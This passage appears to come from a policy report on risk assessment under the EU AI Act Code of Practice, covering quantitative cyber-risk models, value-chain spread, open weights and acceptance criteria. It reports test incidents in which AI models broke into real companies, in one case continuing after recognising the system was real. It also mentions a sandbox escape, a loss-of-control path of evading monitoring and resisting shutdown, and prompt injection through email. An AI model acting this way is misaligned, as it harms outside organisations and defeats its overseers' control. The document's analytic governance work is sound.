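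Measure 3.3 then requires systemic risk modelling, which Samwald and colleagues define as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. This usually means breaking a scenario into steps and using test results and other evidence to judge how the AI model affects each one. Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It needs at least two estimates because the Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

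Both modelling and estimation must be at least state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art or who should help decide. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the state of the art in risk modelling. This gives providers a lot of freedom and will make it harder for the AI Office to show that a particular method falls short.

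### A worked example

For harm that comes from repeated attacks, the basic formula is:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose a provider applies this formula to the hospital scenario. All the numbers here are invented. To succeed, the attackers must get into the hospital's network, take control of it, and lock both the records and their backups. Each step's percentage assumes the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the three percentages gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

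| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 |
| Attackers get in | 20% | 25% |
| They take control of the network | 25% | 30% |
| They lock the records and backups | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 4 | 9 |
| Harm per success | EUR 50 million | EUR 50 million |
| Expected yearly loss | EUR 200 million | EUR 450 million |

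The model adds EUR 250 million to the expected yearly loss. The extra attempts alone would add EUR 100 million, and so would the higher chance of success alone. The other EUR 50 million arises because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed, so a provider that assessed the two increases separately and added the results would underestimate the total.

If the provider's safeguards, such as filters and account bans, remove 60% of the added loss, EUR 100 million remains. If the provider knows only that the safeguards remove between 40% and 80%, the remaining loss is between EUR 150 million and EUR 50 million.

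The other inputs are uncertain too. If the chance of success with the model is between 2% and 5%, the added loss before safeguards ranges from EUR 100 million to EUR 550 million. When the uncertainty about the safeguards is included, the added loss that remains after safeguards is between EUR 20 million and EUR 330 million. The provider then has to decide whether a risk in that range is acceptable.

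### What each form of estimate hides

Measure 3.4 allows the provider to express its estimate as a score, matrix, probability distribution or other adequate format, using words, numbers or both. A provider may therefore rate a risk as "moderate", but it must reach that rating with state-of-the-art methods.

A score combines probability and severity in one label, so a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can get the same rating. It can also hide the effect of safeguards. If the provider in the example rated the risk "moderate" both before and after adding its filters, the label would not show that the added loss had fallen by EUR 150 million.

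A matrix rates probability and severity separately, for example as "unlikely" and "high", or as ranges of percentages and euros. Its weakness is that each cell can cover very different risks. For example, a cell for risks with a yearly probability of 1% to 10% and damage of EUR 100 million to EUR 1 billion covers expected yearly losses from EUR 1 million to EUR 100 million. A rise in probability from 2% to 9% keeps a risk in that cell, but a smaller rise from 9% to 11% moves it to another.

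A probability distribution shows the chance of each level of harm, which an average hides. Four successful attacks a year at EUR 50 million each produce an expected yearly loss of EUR 200 million. So does a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs EUR 20 billion, although in most years that risk causes no loss. But a distribution doesn't show how good its inputs were, and a smooth curve based on nine people's guesses can look as authoritative as one based on a thousand recorded incidents.

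### How researchers have modelled cyberattacks

Other industries have made estimates of this kind for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke reactor accidents into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined those probabilities. In cybersecurity, a leading method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk estimates expected losses in money, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). These losses are difficult to estimate because data is scarce and attacks spread between connected systems.

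*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this tradition to AI. The project, led by SaferAI, produced nine risk models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state hackers engaged in espionage. The formula is the same as in the hospital example, except that it splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker.

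The researchers broke the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They generally kept a tactic only if failing at it could stop the whole attack. They then used incident data, threat reports and case studies to estimate the risk of each scenario when attackers have no significant help from AI, and had an expert review each of these baseline estimates.

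To estimate how AI changes each number, the researchers then used two benchmarks: Cybench, which contains 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely attackers would be to succeed at a particular step, or how many attackers there would be, if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task.

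Expert elicitation is a structured way to turn judgement into numbers when data are scarce. In one study, researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies.

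Because the process takes weeks or months, the human experts estimated AI's effect only for that scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on others, then connected the estimates. The benchmark result affects the number of attackers, the damage and the attack steps. The chance of success at each step also depends on success at the previous step.

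Finally, the researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for every quantity and calculates the resulting loss. In the hospital example, one draw might be 280 attempts, each with a 2.6% chance of success, for a loss of EUR 364 million. The next might be 340 attempts at 4.1%, for EUR 697 million. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Murray and colleagues took all the values in each draw from the same expert, so they never combined one expert's pessimism about the first step with another's optimism about the second.

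### What the estimates showed

The estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI available in October 2025, and it rose most for amateur phishing. Estimated losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. But Murray and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

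The two decreases, for state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are also hard to interpret. The simulated experts suggested that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baselines. Where a baseline included a small chance of very large losses, replacing it with such a range lowered the average, so some of the apparent fall in risk probably comes from the estimation method.

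The main factor behind the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly improved their chance of success or increased the damage.

Comparing human and simulated experts shows how uncertain the totals are. On the ransomware scenario that both groups estimated, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be 2.7% of the human experts' figure (0.3³ = 0.027). The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

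The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their estimates of quantities diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Disagreement is a reason for doubt, and some experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. For others there was almost no relationship. The individual correlations between distance from the average and width of range went from 0.08 to 0.8. This suggests that experts' stated ranges are not equally reliable, though it doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

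Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. A provider would also have to adapt the method to assess a release. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's capabilities, so they don't account for safeguards, and they leave out new defences that potential victims might adopt. They also compare a world with AI to one with almost no AI, but a provider needs to know what its own model adds to the tools attackers already have. Finally, the estimates cover AI as of October 2025, which is out of date because later models have completed full attacks in AISI's simulated company network.

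The workshop paper shares several authors with an earlier proposal, which Jackson and colleagues compare with SaferAI's approach. The earlier proposal also uses a Bayesian network, but it represents the wider set of conditions, including defences, that determine whether a threat crosses a chosen limit, rather than a single chain of attack. This makes it easier to include safeguards, but the network can quickly become unmanageable. A yes-or-no factor that depends on ten others needs a separate probability for each of their 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰). A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders react to them.

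### The dispute over false precision

Many of the events that matter most have never happened, so there are no outcomes to check an estimate against. An insurer can compare its flood model with decades of flood records, but nobody has such a record for AI-enabled catastrophes. Participants in the workshop doubted that more complex risk models were worthwhile when the data were so poor. Jackson and colleagues warn that fine detail may then give a "false sense of accuracy", because the result can depend heavily on assumptions that have little evidence.

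One such assumption is that the steps are independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert thinks the AI is equally likely to be good at all of them (an 80% chance of success at each) or bad at all of them (a 20% chance at each). The average chance per step is 50%, so treating the steps as independent gives 12.5% for the whole attack (0.5³). The correct figure is 26%, the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, so assuming independence cuts the estimated risk by about half. Dependence also becomes harder to handle as a risk model grows, since five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related and ten quantities form 45.

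The total may also be too low because no set of scenarios covers every possible attack. SaferAI favoured types of attack that have been common in the past, which is sensible when data are scarce but excludes attacks that only AI would make possible. Language models used as experts may also have the same blind spots as the model being assessed.

The main reply is that a qualitative label depends on the same kinds of assumptions but doesn't show them. A provider can't reasonably call the hospital risk "moderate" without some idea of how many groups would try an attack, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do. If the provider publishes its numbers, a critic who thinks attackers would take control of the network 50% of the time, instead of 30%, can recalculate the chance of success as 5% and the yearly loss as EUR 750 million. If it publishes only the label, the critic can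 only argue that "moderate" should be "high". Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain estimates because experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

Numerical estimates can also help compare safeguards, even when the estimated total is badly wrong. In the hospital example, a safeguard that halves the number of attempts halves the expected loss, whether each successful attack costs EUR 5 million or EUR 500 million. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several risk models with different assumptions. If the total damage differs between models but the same safeguards help most in all of them, the provider has good reason to put those safeguards first.

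This reply is a convincing argument against using labels alone, but it doesn't justify every use of the numbers. A provider can know which safeguard works best without knowing whether the remaining risk is small enough. To judge that, it needs a cautious upper estimate, and Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may produce only lower bounds. The objection is therefore strongest when a provider compares its estimate with a limit, which is when it most wants a precise figure. Several people who wrote the workshop paper, including Murray, also worked on SaferAI's risk models, so the paper is not an independent review. Its criticisms are more convincing, however, because they come partly from people who support the method.

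A reasonable compromise is to give a range, identify the assumptions that affect it most, and test those assumptions where possible. Jackson and colleagues recommend using randomised trials to check parts of a risk model. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could inform one part of a biological scenario. Its results were too uncertain to narrow the range much, but they would at least base it on observation.

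### Which risks suit the method least

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to SaferAI's cyber study, aims to cover all four specified risks. It starts with cyber offence because AI is already increasing that risk and the field is well suited to quantification. Cyberattacks are frequent, many of their costs are financial, and ATT&CK provides an established vocabulary for their steps. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent framework exists for the other three risks.

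The method probably works least well for loss of control. There are no past cases from which to estimate how often it happens, and it is unclear what would count as an attempt. A provider could still describe a sequence in which a model pursues a goal its users did not set, evades monitoring, gains access to outside computers and resists shutdown. Tests can show whether a model can take some of these steps, and sometimes how often it does so in an artificial setting, but not how often the whole sequence would occur in the world. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that can evade one safeguard may well be able to evade the next.

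Attacks with biological and other mass-casualty weapons are rare but can be extremely severe, so a few unlikely disasters may account for most of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate. Multiplying the historical frequency also doesn't work for a type of attack that has never happened, because the result is always zero. The provider would have to estimate the new frequency directly, with much less evidence.

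Harmful manipulation is easier to study experimentally, but its effects on society are hard to express as a number of successful attacks. A provider might estimate how many votes a persuasion campaign would change, but there is no agreed way to put a price on a distorted election. A provider could also measure harm in units other than money, such as the number of people who would lose an opportunity because of discrimination in hiring.

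A provider can use broad bands instead of exact figures when even rough probabilities would be guesses. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues for tracing how features of an AI system could lead to harm, assigning each risk to a band, and recording the assumptions and uncertainty behind the choice. For loss of control, giving a band with clear reasons would be more honest than giving a percentage, and the band would still be much easier to challenge than the word "moderate" on its own.

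## How value-chain risks are assessed

Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". An estimate for one scenario, such as an attack on a regional hospital, doesn't show how many other organisations the same cause could reach. To find that out, the provider has to trace how a fault or a dangerous capability could spread:

- A flaw in one model appears in every product built on it.
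- Many organisations depend on the same few providers, so one outage or faulty update affects all of them.
- Someone modifies the model and removes its safeguards.
- A company connects the model to tools, other AI agents or critical systems that the provider never tested it with.
- People keep using openly released weights (the model's trained parameters) after the provider has found a fault, because nobody can recall the copies.
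- Something goes wrong upstream, in the data, infrastructure or contractors that the provider relies on.

Hacker and colleagues classify the routes to systemic risk by what fails together. A single widely used model can fail, and their example is a biased language model that distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Several models can also fail in the same way at the same time. Finally, a model can become part of a large platform that amplifies its errors, or of an institution such as a police force that acts on them.

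### A thousand services

If 1,000 services each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, an average of ten will fail that year. This average is the same whether the services fail for unrelated reasons or all share one model with a hidden fault, so assessors can't use it to tell which situation they face.

The variance can, because it measures how much the number of failures differs from year to year. Let *n* be the number of services, *p* each one's chance of failure, and *r* the correlation between any two of them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always fail together). Each service contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Each service also forms a pair with the *n* − 1 others, and each of those pairings adds *r* times the same amount. The total is therefore:

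variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical distance from the average.

| Correlation (*r*) | Expected failures | Standard deviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | Nearly every year has between 4 and 16 failures |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | Some years are far worse than others |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | All 1,000 fail in one year out of 100, and none in the others |

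Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if failures were independent. The same correlation can result from very different patterns of failure. All 1,000 services might fail together about once in a thousand years, with about nine unrelated failures in each of the other years. Alternatively, about 110 might fail together once every 11 years, with no failures in between. A provider therefore needs to estimate *r* and also describe the common cause and how many services it would affect.

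Simultaneous failures can also do more harm per failure. If ten of 1,000 hospitals lose their records system, they can send patients to neighbouring hospitals, but they can't do this if all 1,000 lose it at once.

### Concentration and shared errors

The correlation depends partly on how many services use the same model. If services on the same model always fail together and services on different models fail independently, *r* is roughly the sum of the squared market shares, which is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000. With ten providers of equal size, *r* is about 0.1. With three providers that have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, as in the earlier example of accounting tools, *r* is about 0.54 and the standard deviation for 1,000 services rises to about 73. Splitting the smallest provider in two would hardly change this, because most of the risk comes from the largest.

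Using several models helps less if they make the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of financial firms whose models all react the same way to a market signal. Hacker and colleagues attribute such shared failures to similar training data or architectures. Their framework is conceptual and doesn't provide a value for *r*, so a provider that uses it still has to measure how often models fail together.

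Testers can measure how much two models' errors overlap by giving both the same questions. If each model is wrong on 10% of them and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on the same 4%, the correlation between their errors is (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.33. Some of this overlap may arise because certain questions are hard for every model, so testers should compare questions of similar difficulty. They should also check whether the models give the same wrong answer, because banks that rely on them and all make the same bad trade can move a market, whereas different bad trades may partly cancel out.

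Correlated errors are only one kind of shared failure. Two models that never make the same mistake can still go offline together if they run in the same data centre. A provider therefore needs separate estimates of how likely models are to give the same wrong answer, go offline together, or have their safeguards defeated by the same attack.

### Testing the model where people will use it

The Code's list of risk sources includes the number of business users and end-users, counting people who use the model inside another company's product. The total alone can mislead, because a failure in software used by 200 hospitals would probably do more harm than a failure in a game with ten million players. The provider should therefore find out which of its customers supply many other organisations and which work in critical sectors.

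Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires the provider to test the model in its expected context, taking into account integrations that are planned or under consideration. The provider must also consider how people already use similar models, if it knows about those uses and can't rule them out for its own model. For example, if customers connected the previous model to payment systems, testing the new one only as a chatbot would not be enough.

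An AI system can do well in its developer's office and still be easy to exploit elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's experiment with Claude running an office vending machine. The first version lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with a better model and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The experiment was not a controlled comparison.

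No provider can test every integration. A model with 20 tools can use them in 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Some combinations are riskier than their parts. Reading email and paying invoices are ordinary tasks, but a model that does both might follow payment instructions hidden in a stranger's message. It makes sense to start testing with combinations that expose the model to outsiders' text and also let it do something harmful or hard to undo.

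The provider has to make assumptions about everything it can't test. Samwald and colleagues require the Model Report to explain assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and integrate it into AI systems. These assumptions are most useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the provider can check after release whether "hospitals will use the model only for administrative work" was correct, but "customers will use the model responsibly" is too vague to check.

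### Information passed down the chain and back

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires model providers to supply documentation to companies that build on their models, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents. According to the European Commission, providers must offer this documentation without waiting for a request. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and input formats, the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Some providers of open-source models are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk.

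The Commission's summary of the documentation's contents doesn't mention safety test results or how often safeguards fail. A company building a medical tool could therefore learn which file formats the model accepts but not how often it generates made-up dosages. But the documentation is also supposed to help downstream providers understand the model's limitations, which is a good reason to include such results.

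Under the 2026 amendments, a company that adapts an existing AI system to a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must help it comply. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that this help includes disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

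Providers also need information from those who use or build on their models. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must make it easier for modifiers, downstream providers and users to report serious incidents, for example by telling them about direct reporting channels. Pooling reports can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. If 50 companies each see the same failure twice, each may dismiss it as a glitch, but a provider that receives all 100 reports can see that the model is probably at fault. But a downstream company may not report a failure if it blames its own software or fears bad publicity.

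Even with good reporting, the provider sees only part of the chain. The Code requires it to document how its model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". A provider that hosts its own model may see requests and replies, but not what a customer's software does with a reply or how many people are affected. It also doesn't know who its competitors' customers are, so it can't calculate how dependent a whole sector is on a few models. A regulator could calculate this by collecting customer figures from every large provider.

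### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model legally remains the same model if its provider continues to train it. Another company that trains the model further becomes the provider of a new one if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume such a change if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

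The model in the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, required about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who modifies this model would cross the threshold at 4 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training it on another 6.7 trillion tokens. Few companies that adapt a model to their own documents will come close to that.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model required, it can use a fixed threshold, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. For models with systemic risk, this is one-third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The August 2026 version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* still included the one-third rule.

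A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the resulting model has systemic risk, the modifier has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including notifying the Commission and assessing the risks.

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Suppose someone retrains the same model on 10 million tokens of examples that teach it to comply with harmful requests. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^18 operations, about 1/670,000 of the threshold. If the retraining works, it could increase the risk far more than a much larger modification that teaches the model Lithuanian.

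The guidelines could be read to treat someone who removes a model's safeguards as a provider, because the removal may significantly change the systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment of what counts as significant. But the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and on that reading the person who removed the safeguards would not qualify. The original provider therefore can't assume that someone else will assess small but dangerous modifications, and has to treat them as part of its own model's risk.

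A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If a developer explicitly excludes the EU from its model's permitted markets and another company builds the model into a system sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider. A small business could then be responsible for assessing a model it did not train and may not be able to examine properly.

### Weights that nobody can recall

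A provider that hosts its model can correct a fault for all its customers by updating its own servers. It can also block an abusive account or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider has none of these controls over their copies. Companies running their own copies still have the fault until they install a corrected version, and anyone who wants to misuse the original version can keep it.

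When a provider releases a model's weights openly, filters on its own servers don't protect downloaded copies, and anyone running a copy can fine-tune it or remove any safeguards supplied with it. The Code requires safeguards to suit the release strategy and to be robust against such attacks. The most relevant tests before release are therefore those that estimate the model's risk after a skilled attacker has tried to remove its safeguards. The provider should also allow for future improvements in tools and elicitation, because the same weights may be able to do more in two years than on the day of release.

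The Code suggests delaying the release of model weights for download as one safeguard. The provider could offer the model through its own servers for several months, study how people use and attack it, and then decide whether to release the weights. This would provide some evidence about misuse before a release that cannot be undone, though it would not reveal every future misuse.

Open weights can also reduce risk. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep working if the provider has an outage, goes bankrupt or issues a bad update. Outside researchers can examine the model without permission. These benefits are greatest where dependence on a few providers is the main concern. Because released weights cannot be recalled, release is most worrying for capabilities such as weapons development, where a few malicious users could do great harm. Open copies also share any flaw in the weights, so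 a single flaw can affect many companies at once even if each runs the model on its own servers.

One company's decision to release its model's weights can also lower the security required of its competitors. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model has freely downloadable weights, since there is little point in guarding a model against theft if thieves can download a better one.

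### Failures upstream: the misconfigured tests

Risks can enter the chain before a model reaches customers. An attacker may plant examples in the training data, or a contractor may leak the weights. The Code requires providers to check training data for signs of tampering, keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, and run background checks on contractors who could access them. These measures mainly protect the model, but in 2026 several models harmed outside organisations while being tested for risks.

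Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests the company ran with Irregular, which builds and operates cyber test environments. Claude's task was to find a hidden flag on a simulated network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither of them noticed.

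In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically scans new packages. Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, although the company had nothing to do with the test.

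In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The earliest of the three incidents was in April, but Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to begin a review on 23 July. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to breaches. Spot checks can easily miss events this rare. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the breaches themselves.

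Like Anthropic's models, models from Meta and OpenAI broke into outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular stressed that these cases did not involve a "sandbox escape", in which a model breaks out of an isolated environment, and said it had no current open issues. The Record also distinguishes the Irregular cases from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models did escape.

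Three competing developers relied on the same contractor, which is the most important point for value-chain assessment. Outside testing can give each developer a view independent of its own staff, but problems in the contractor's environments can affect all three. A regulator that treated the three companies' tests as separate sources of assurance would have missed this shared dependence.

A provider can treat a testing contractor much like any other critical supplier. It can list what each contractor's environment connects to, then check whether the internet can be reached from inside before running the model there. It can also monitor every run automatically. Anthropic recommends checking every route to the internet, monitoring tests in real time and holding contractors' systems to higher security standards. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have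 prevented the incidents. Such instructions could help, but a provider shouldn't rely on them alone, because testing is partly meant to find out how the model behaves.

### Who should have the duties

The model's provider can often fix a shared problem most cheaply. If a thorough cyber evaluation cost EUR 500,000, repeating it at 1,000 downstream companies would cost EUR 500 million, and many of them would lack the necessary experts or access to the model without its safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data. Fixing the model is more reliable than asking every company that builds an agent on it to add its own filter.

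Fairness is another argument for holding the provider responsible, since it chose the training data and the release strategy and usually has more money and expertise than its customers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that software companies in the United States have shifted responsibility for risk onto users who had little practical control over it. A provider could do the same by banning dangerous uses in its terms while making no serious effort to prevent them.

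A provider doesn't control everything that makes its model dangerous. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can't fully anticipate risks that arise from a particular combination of agent software, tools and surroundings. For example, the company that connects a model to a hospital's prescription system decides whether a doctor must approve each prescription. That company can also investigate errors in patient records that the model's provider will never see. If the provider alone were responsible, it might restrict the model for everyone to prevent harm in a few settings, and downstream companies would have less reason to be careful.

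The AI Act divides duties among the organisations in a model's value chain. The division works best when each organisation is responsible for what it can examine and change, and passes on what the others need to know. A model's provider should measure the model's dangerous capabilities and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A company that builds an agent should test the permissions it gives the model, and the organisation using the agent should make sure staff can intervene.

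The weakest point in the value chain is between the model's provider and the providers of high-risk systems. A company might fine-tune a model with far less than one-third of its original training compute and sell a general-purpose agent built on it. The company would not normally become a model provider, and whether its agent counted as high-risk would depend partly on the agent's stated purpose. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, would make the high-risk classification harder to avoid. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials suggested such uses were feasible.

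A company that consistently excludes high-risk uses could stay outside the high-risk rules even if its agent spreads a serious fault to many businesses. The original model's provider would then be the only company required to assess the systemic risk, and it would have limited information about what its customer had changed.

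## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once a provider has estimated a model's risks and traced how they could spread, it has to decide whether they are small enough for it to go ahead. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a limit, such as a maximum number of deaths or a maximum loss per year. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each provider writes its own acceptance criteria, justifies them and applies them to its model.

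### What the criteria must contain

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The provider must define each tier by what the model can do, and may add the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. For biological weapons, a lower tier might be "helps a trained biologist work faster" and a higher one "enables a novice to produce a known virus". To make the higher tier measurable, the provider would have to specify a test and a result, such as a success rate among novices in a laboratory trial.

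There must be at least one tier that the model has not reached, so that a further gain in capability can still trigger new safeguards. The Framework must also describe the safeguards each tier would require. For every risk with tiers, it must estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

If tiers don't suit a risk outside the four specified ones, the provider can use other criteria. Tiers probably don't suit discrimination in hiring, since more capable models are not consistently more or less biased. The provider might instead accept the risk if the model's shortlisting rates for two groups of names differ by less than one percentage point. Detecting a one-point gap takes about 33,000 CVs per group, more than nine times as many as detecting the three-point gap in the earlier audit example.

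The provider has to judge each risk separately and then the overall risk, but the Code gives no method for combining the individual risks. If a model poses five independent risks of catastrophe, each with a yearly probability of 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 4.9%. In practice the risks may be linked, because a single jailbreak could defeat the safeguards against several of them. Some harms also can't be added together, such as a ransomware loss measured in euros and a distorted election.

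Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, the analysis and the decision on acceptability.

### How the safety margin can decide the outcome

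The provider must apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk, such as later gains in capability. The margin must also allow for weak assessments, such as tests that did not draw out the model's full abilities, and for safeguards that people get around or switch off.

In the earlier hospital example, the model adds EUR 250 million to expected yearly losses and the safeguards remove 60% of that, leaving EUR 100 million. Suppose the provider has set a limit of EUR 120 million a year. The central estimate is below the limit, but the provider knows only that its safeguards remove between 40% and 80% of the added loss, so the remaining loss could be as high as EUR 150 million. Whether the provider can release the model therefore depends on whether it compares the central estimate or the upper bound with the limit.

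A provider that uses the upper bound can still pass by improving its safeguards until they remove at least 52% of the added loss even on the pessimistic estimate (250 × 0.48 = 120). It can also test its existing safeguards more thoroughly. If better tests showed that they remove between 55% and 65%, the upper bound would fall to EUR 112.5 million without any change to the safeguards. Such a margin gives companies a reason to pay for good evidence. The provider could also raise the limit to EUR 150 million, but it would have to justify the new figure.

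This calculation covers only the uncertainty about safeguards. If they work as expected, the added loss can grow by 20%, to EUR 300 million, before the remaining loss reaches the limit. A new software tool or a better way of prompting the model could cause that much growth within months. The attackers' chance of success is also uncertain. On the most pessimistic figure, the model adds EUR 550 million in losses, and the safeguards would have to remove at least 78% of that to keep the remaining loss within the limit. A provider could reasonably object that all the worst cases are unlikely to happen together. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so the provider has to justify the one it chooses.

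Tiers also need a margin for uncertainty in test results. Claude Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's simulated company network was three successes in ten attempts. If a tier began at a 50% success rate, that result would fall below it, but ten attempts are too few to rule out a true rate of 50% or more. A cautious provider would run more attempts or treat the tier as reached.

### Why providers prefer capability tiers to loss limits

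A signatory could not rely on the EUR 120 million limit alone. Ransomware attacks fall under cyber offence, one of the four specified risks, so the provider has to define capability tiers and can use the loss estimate only to supplement them.

Tiers also have practical advantages over loss limits. In SaferAI's study of cyber risk, estimates of the increase in total risk from human experts and simulated ones could differ more than tenfold. A limit of EUR 120 million gives little guidance if the true figure could be EUR 30 million or EUR 300 million. Capability is easier to establish because a provider can measure it with its own tests before release, while losses also depend on factors it doesn't control, such as how many criminals try an attack and how well hospitals back up their records. A provider that published a loss limit for weapons risks would also have to state how many deaths it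 was prepared to accept.

A capability tier describes the danger before safeguards, so two models can share a tier even if safeguards remove 40% of the added risk from one and 80% from the other. A sample framework by METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, therefore compares the assessment with the risk tiers and then evaluates how well the safeguards work against the measured level of risk. Providers usually express this second judgement in words. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for safeguards against misuse. A company can therefore define its tiers well and still decide almost entirely at its own discretion whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

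### The providers' frameworks compared

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, explains the company's two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, covers all four specified risks and is the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code.

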